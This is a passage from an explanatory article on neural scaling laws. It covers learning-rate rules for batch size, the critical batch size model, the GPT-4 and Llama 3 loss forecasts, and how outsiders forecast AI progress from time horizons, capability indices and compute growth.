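Practitioners found the linear scaling rule by experience before theory explained it. Simon and colleagues trace it to a 2017 paper by Goyal and others. Under the rule, developers who multiply the batch size by some factor should multiply the learning rate by the same factor. Two steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η and gradients g₁ and g₂ move the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂). One step on the combined batch at twice the rate moves them by −2η × (g₁ + g₂)/2, which is the same. The match is only approximate, because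 the two-step version computes g₂ after the first step has moved the weights.

Theorists later derived the rule by treating training as a smooth path with random noise, as in the functional scaling law. The same approach gave a new result for Adam, which divides each gradient by its typical size. With small batches, that size comes mostly from noise. Over k steps, random steps of size η add up to about η√k, so a single step that replaces them should be √k times as large. If the batch size is quadrupled, the learning rate should be four times as high for plain gradient descent but only twice as high for Adam.

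These rules adjust the learning rate to a batch size but don't help to choose the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so training takes fewer steps, but the gain shrinks once the gradient is already accurate. In 2018, McCandlish and others proposed a simple model of this trade-off:

steps = S × (1 + B*/B)

tokens = S × B* × (1 + B/B*)

B is the batch size, S is the smallest possible number of steps, and B* is the critical batch size. Suppose S is 10,000 and B* is one million tokens.

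| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 4 million | 12,500 | 50 billion |

Going from the smallest batch to the critical one cuts the steps by 60% and uses 60% more tokens. Increasing the batch again to the largest size cuts the steps by only another 38% and uses two and a half times as many tokens. Developers who want to finish training sooner may still choose the largest batch, because many chips can process it in parallel.

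A theory of aggregates has guided practice in one modest but clear case. McCandlish's group estimated B* from the amount of noise in the gradient, an aggregate quantity that developers can measure during a run. Kaplan's group then used the model to correct their exponent for batch size.

### Budgets and the GPT-4 forecast

Fitted laws, first Kaplan's and then Hoffmann's, have had far more influence than theory on how developers divide compute between model size and data. OpenAI also used a fitted law to predict GPT-4's loss, according to its 2023 report on the model. The company fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of computer code shortly after training began, without using any results from that run, and the measured loss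 was very close. OpenAI also used runs with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often the model would solve a selection of programming problems.

This extrapolation spanned a much larger factor than the few hundred in the published tests described earlier. But outsiders couldn't check it, because the report left out GPT-4's size, training compute and data, and its chart gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The report described a successful forecast, so readers can't tell how often OpenAI's other forecasts had failed. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the best scores after post-training, started from the report's goal of "predictable scaling".

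Developers of the leading closed models have mostly kept their scaling laws private, but Meta disclosed more about Llama 3 in 2024. Its researchers fitted a law to runs of up to 10^22 operations and extrapolated it to a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The law predicted that the best model for that budget would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, and they trained one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion. The predicted optimum has about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Hoffmann's widely used ratio, which would have led to a larger model trained on less text. As with Chinchilla, the loss changed little around the optimum.

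### Forecasting AI progress from outside

An outsider trying to predict the final loss of a company's next model would need to know the model's training compute, how the company will divide that compute between parameters and tokens, and what text it will use to measure the loss. The outsider would also need a scaling law fitted to smaller models with the same data and training recipe. Companies publish very little of this information for the leading closed models of 2026.

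Uncertainty about compute is the smallest of these problems. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, Besiroglu's formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.07 nats. Misestimating the compute by a factor of three changes the forecast by less than 0.02 nats. Changing the tokenizer matters much more. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a loss of 1.9 nats per token becomes 2.1, although the predictions are no worse. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the loss per character, but they still need to know the training data.

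Even with a correct loss forecast, an outsider would still have to work out what the loss implies about a model's abilities, which is difficult across different training data and after post-training. The curves of Zhang and colleagues avoid this step by estimating upper limits on scores directly from compute, but compute turned out to be a limited guide. On models released after those used in the fit, the curves' error was only about a fifth lower than that of a constant ceiling that ignored compute. The error measure is designed for upper limits, so this doesn't mean that compute explains a fifth of the variation in scores.

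Public forecasts of AI progress therefore tend to rely on other quantities. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has extrapolated the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI could automate AI research. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests into a capabilities index. Some forecasters also use AI companies' revenue, which reflects what customers will pay for. Outsiders can obtain these figures without knowing how a company trained its model. The figures also include the effects of post-training, which a pretraining loss leaves out.

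These forecasts are also fitted laws, and they usually extrapolate over calendar time. A trend over time combines growth in spending with better methods, so it doesn't show what would happen if either slowed. A scaling law gives part of the answer. If compute grows fourfold in a year and the recipe stays the same, an exponent of 0.178 implies that the reducible loss falls by 22%, compared with 12% if compute only doubles. Forecasters could use such figures to estimate how much a shortage of chips or money would slow pretraining.

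Loss figures could also help to show how much progress comes from better methods rather than larger budgets. If developers measured loss per character on the same new, unpublished text, outsiders could see how much less compute a new method needed to reach the same loss as an older one. Changes in training data would complicate the comparison, since a company could improve its loss on that text by training on more text like it. The figures wouldn't be enough to predict when models could do a month of skilled work unaided, because that depends on abilities developers add after pretraining and on how loss relates to those abilities.
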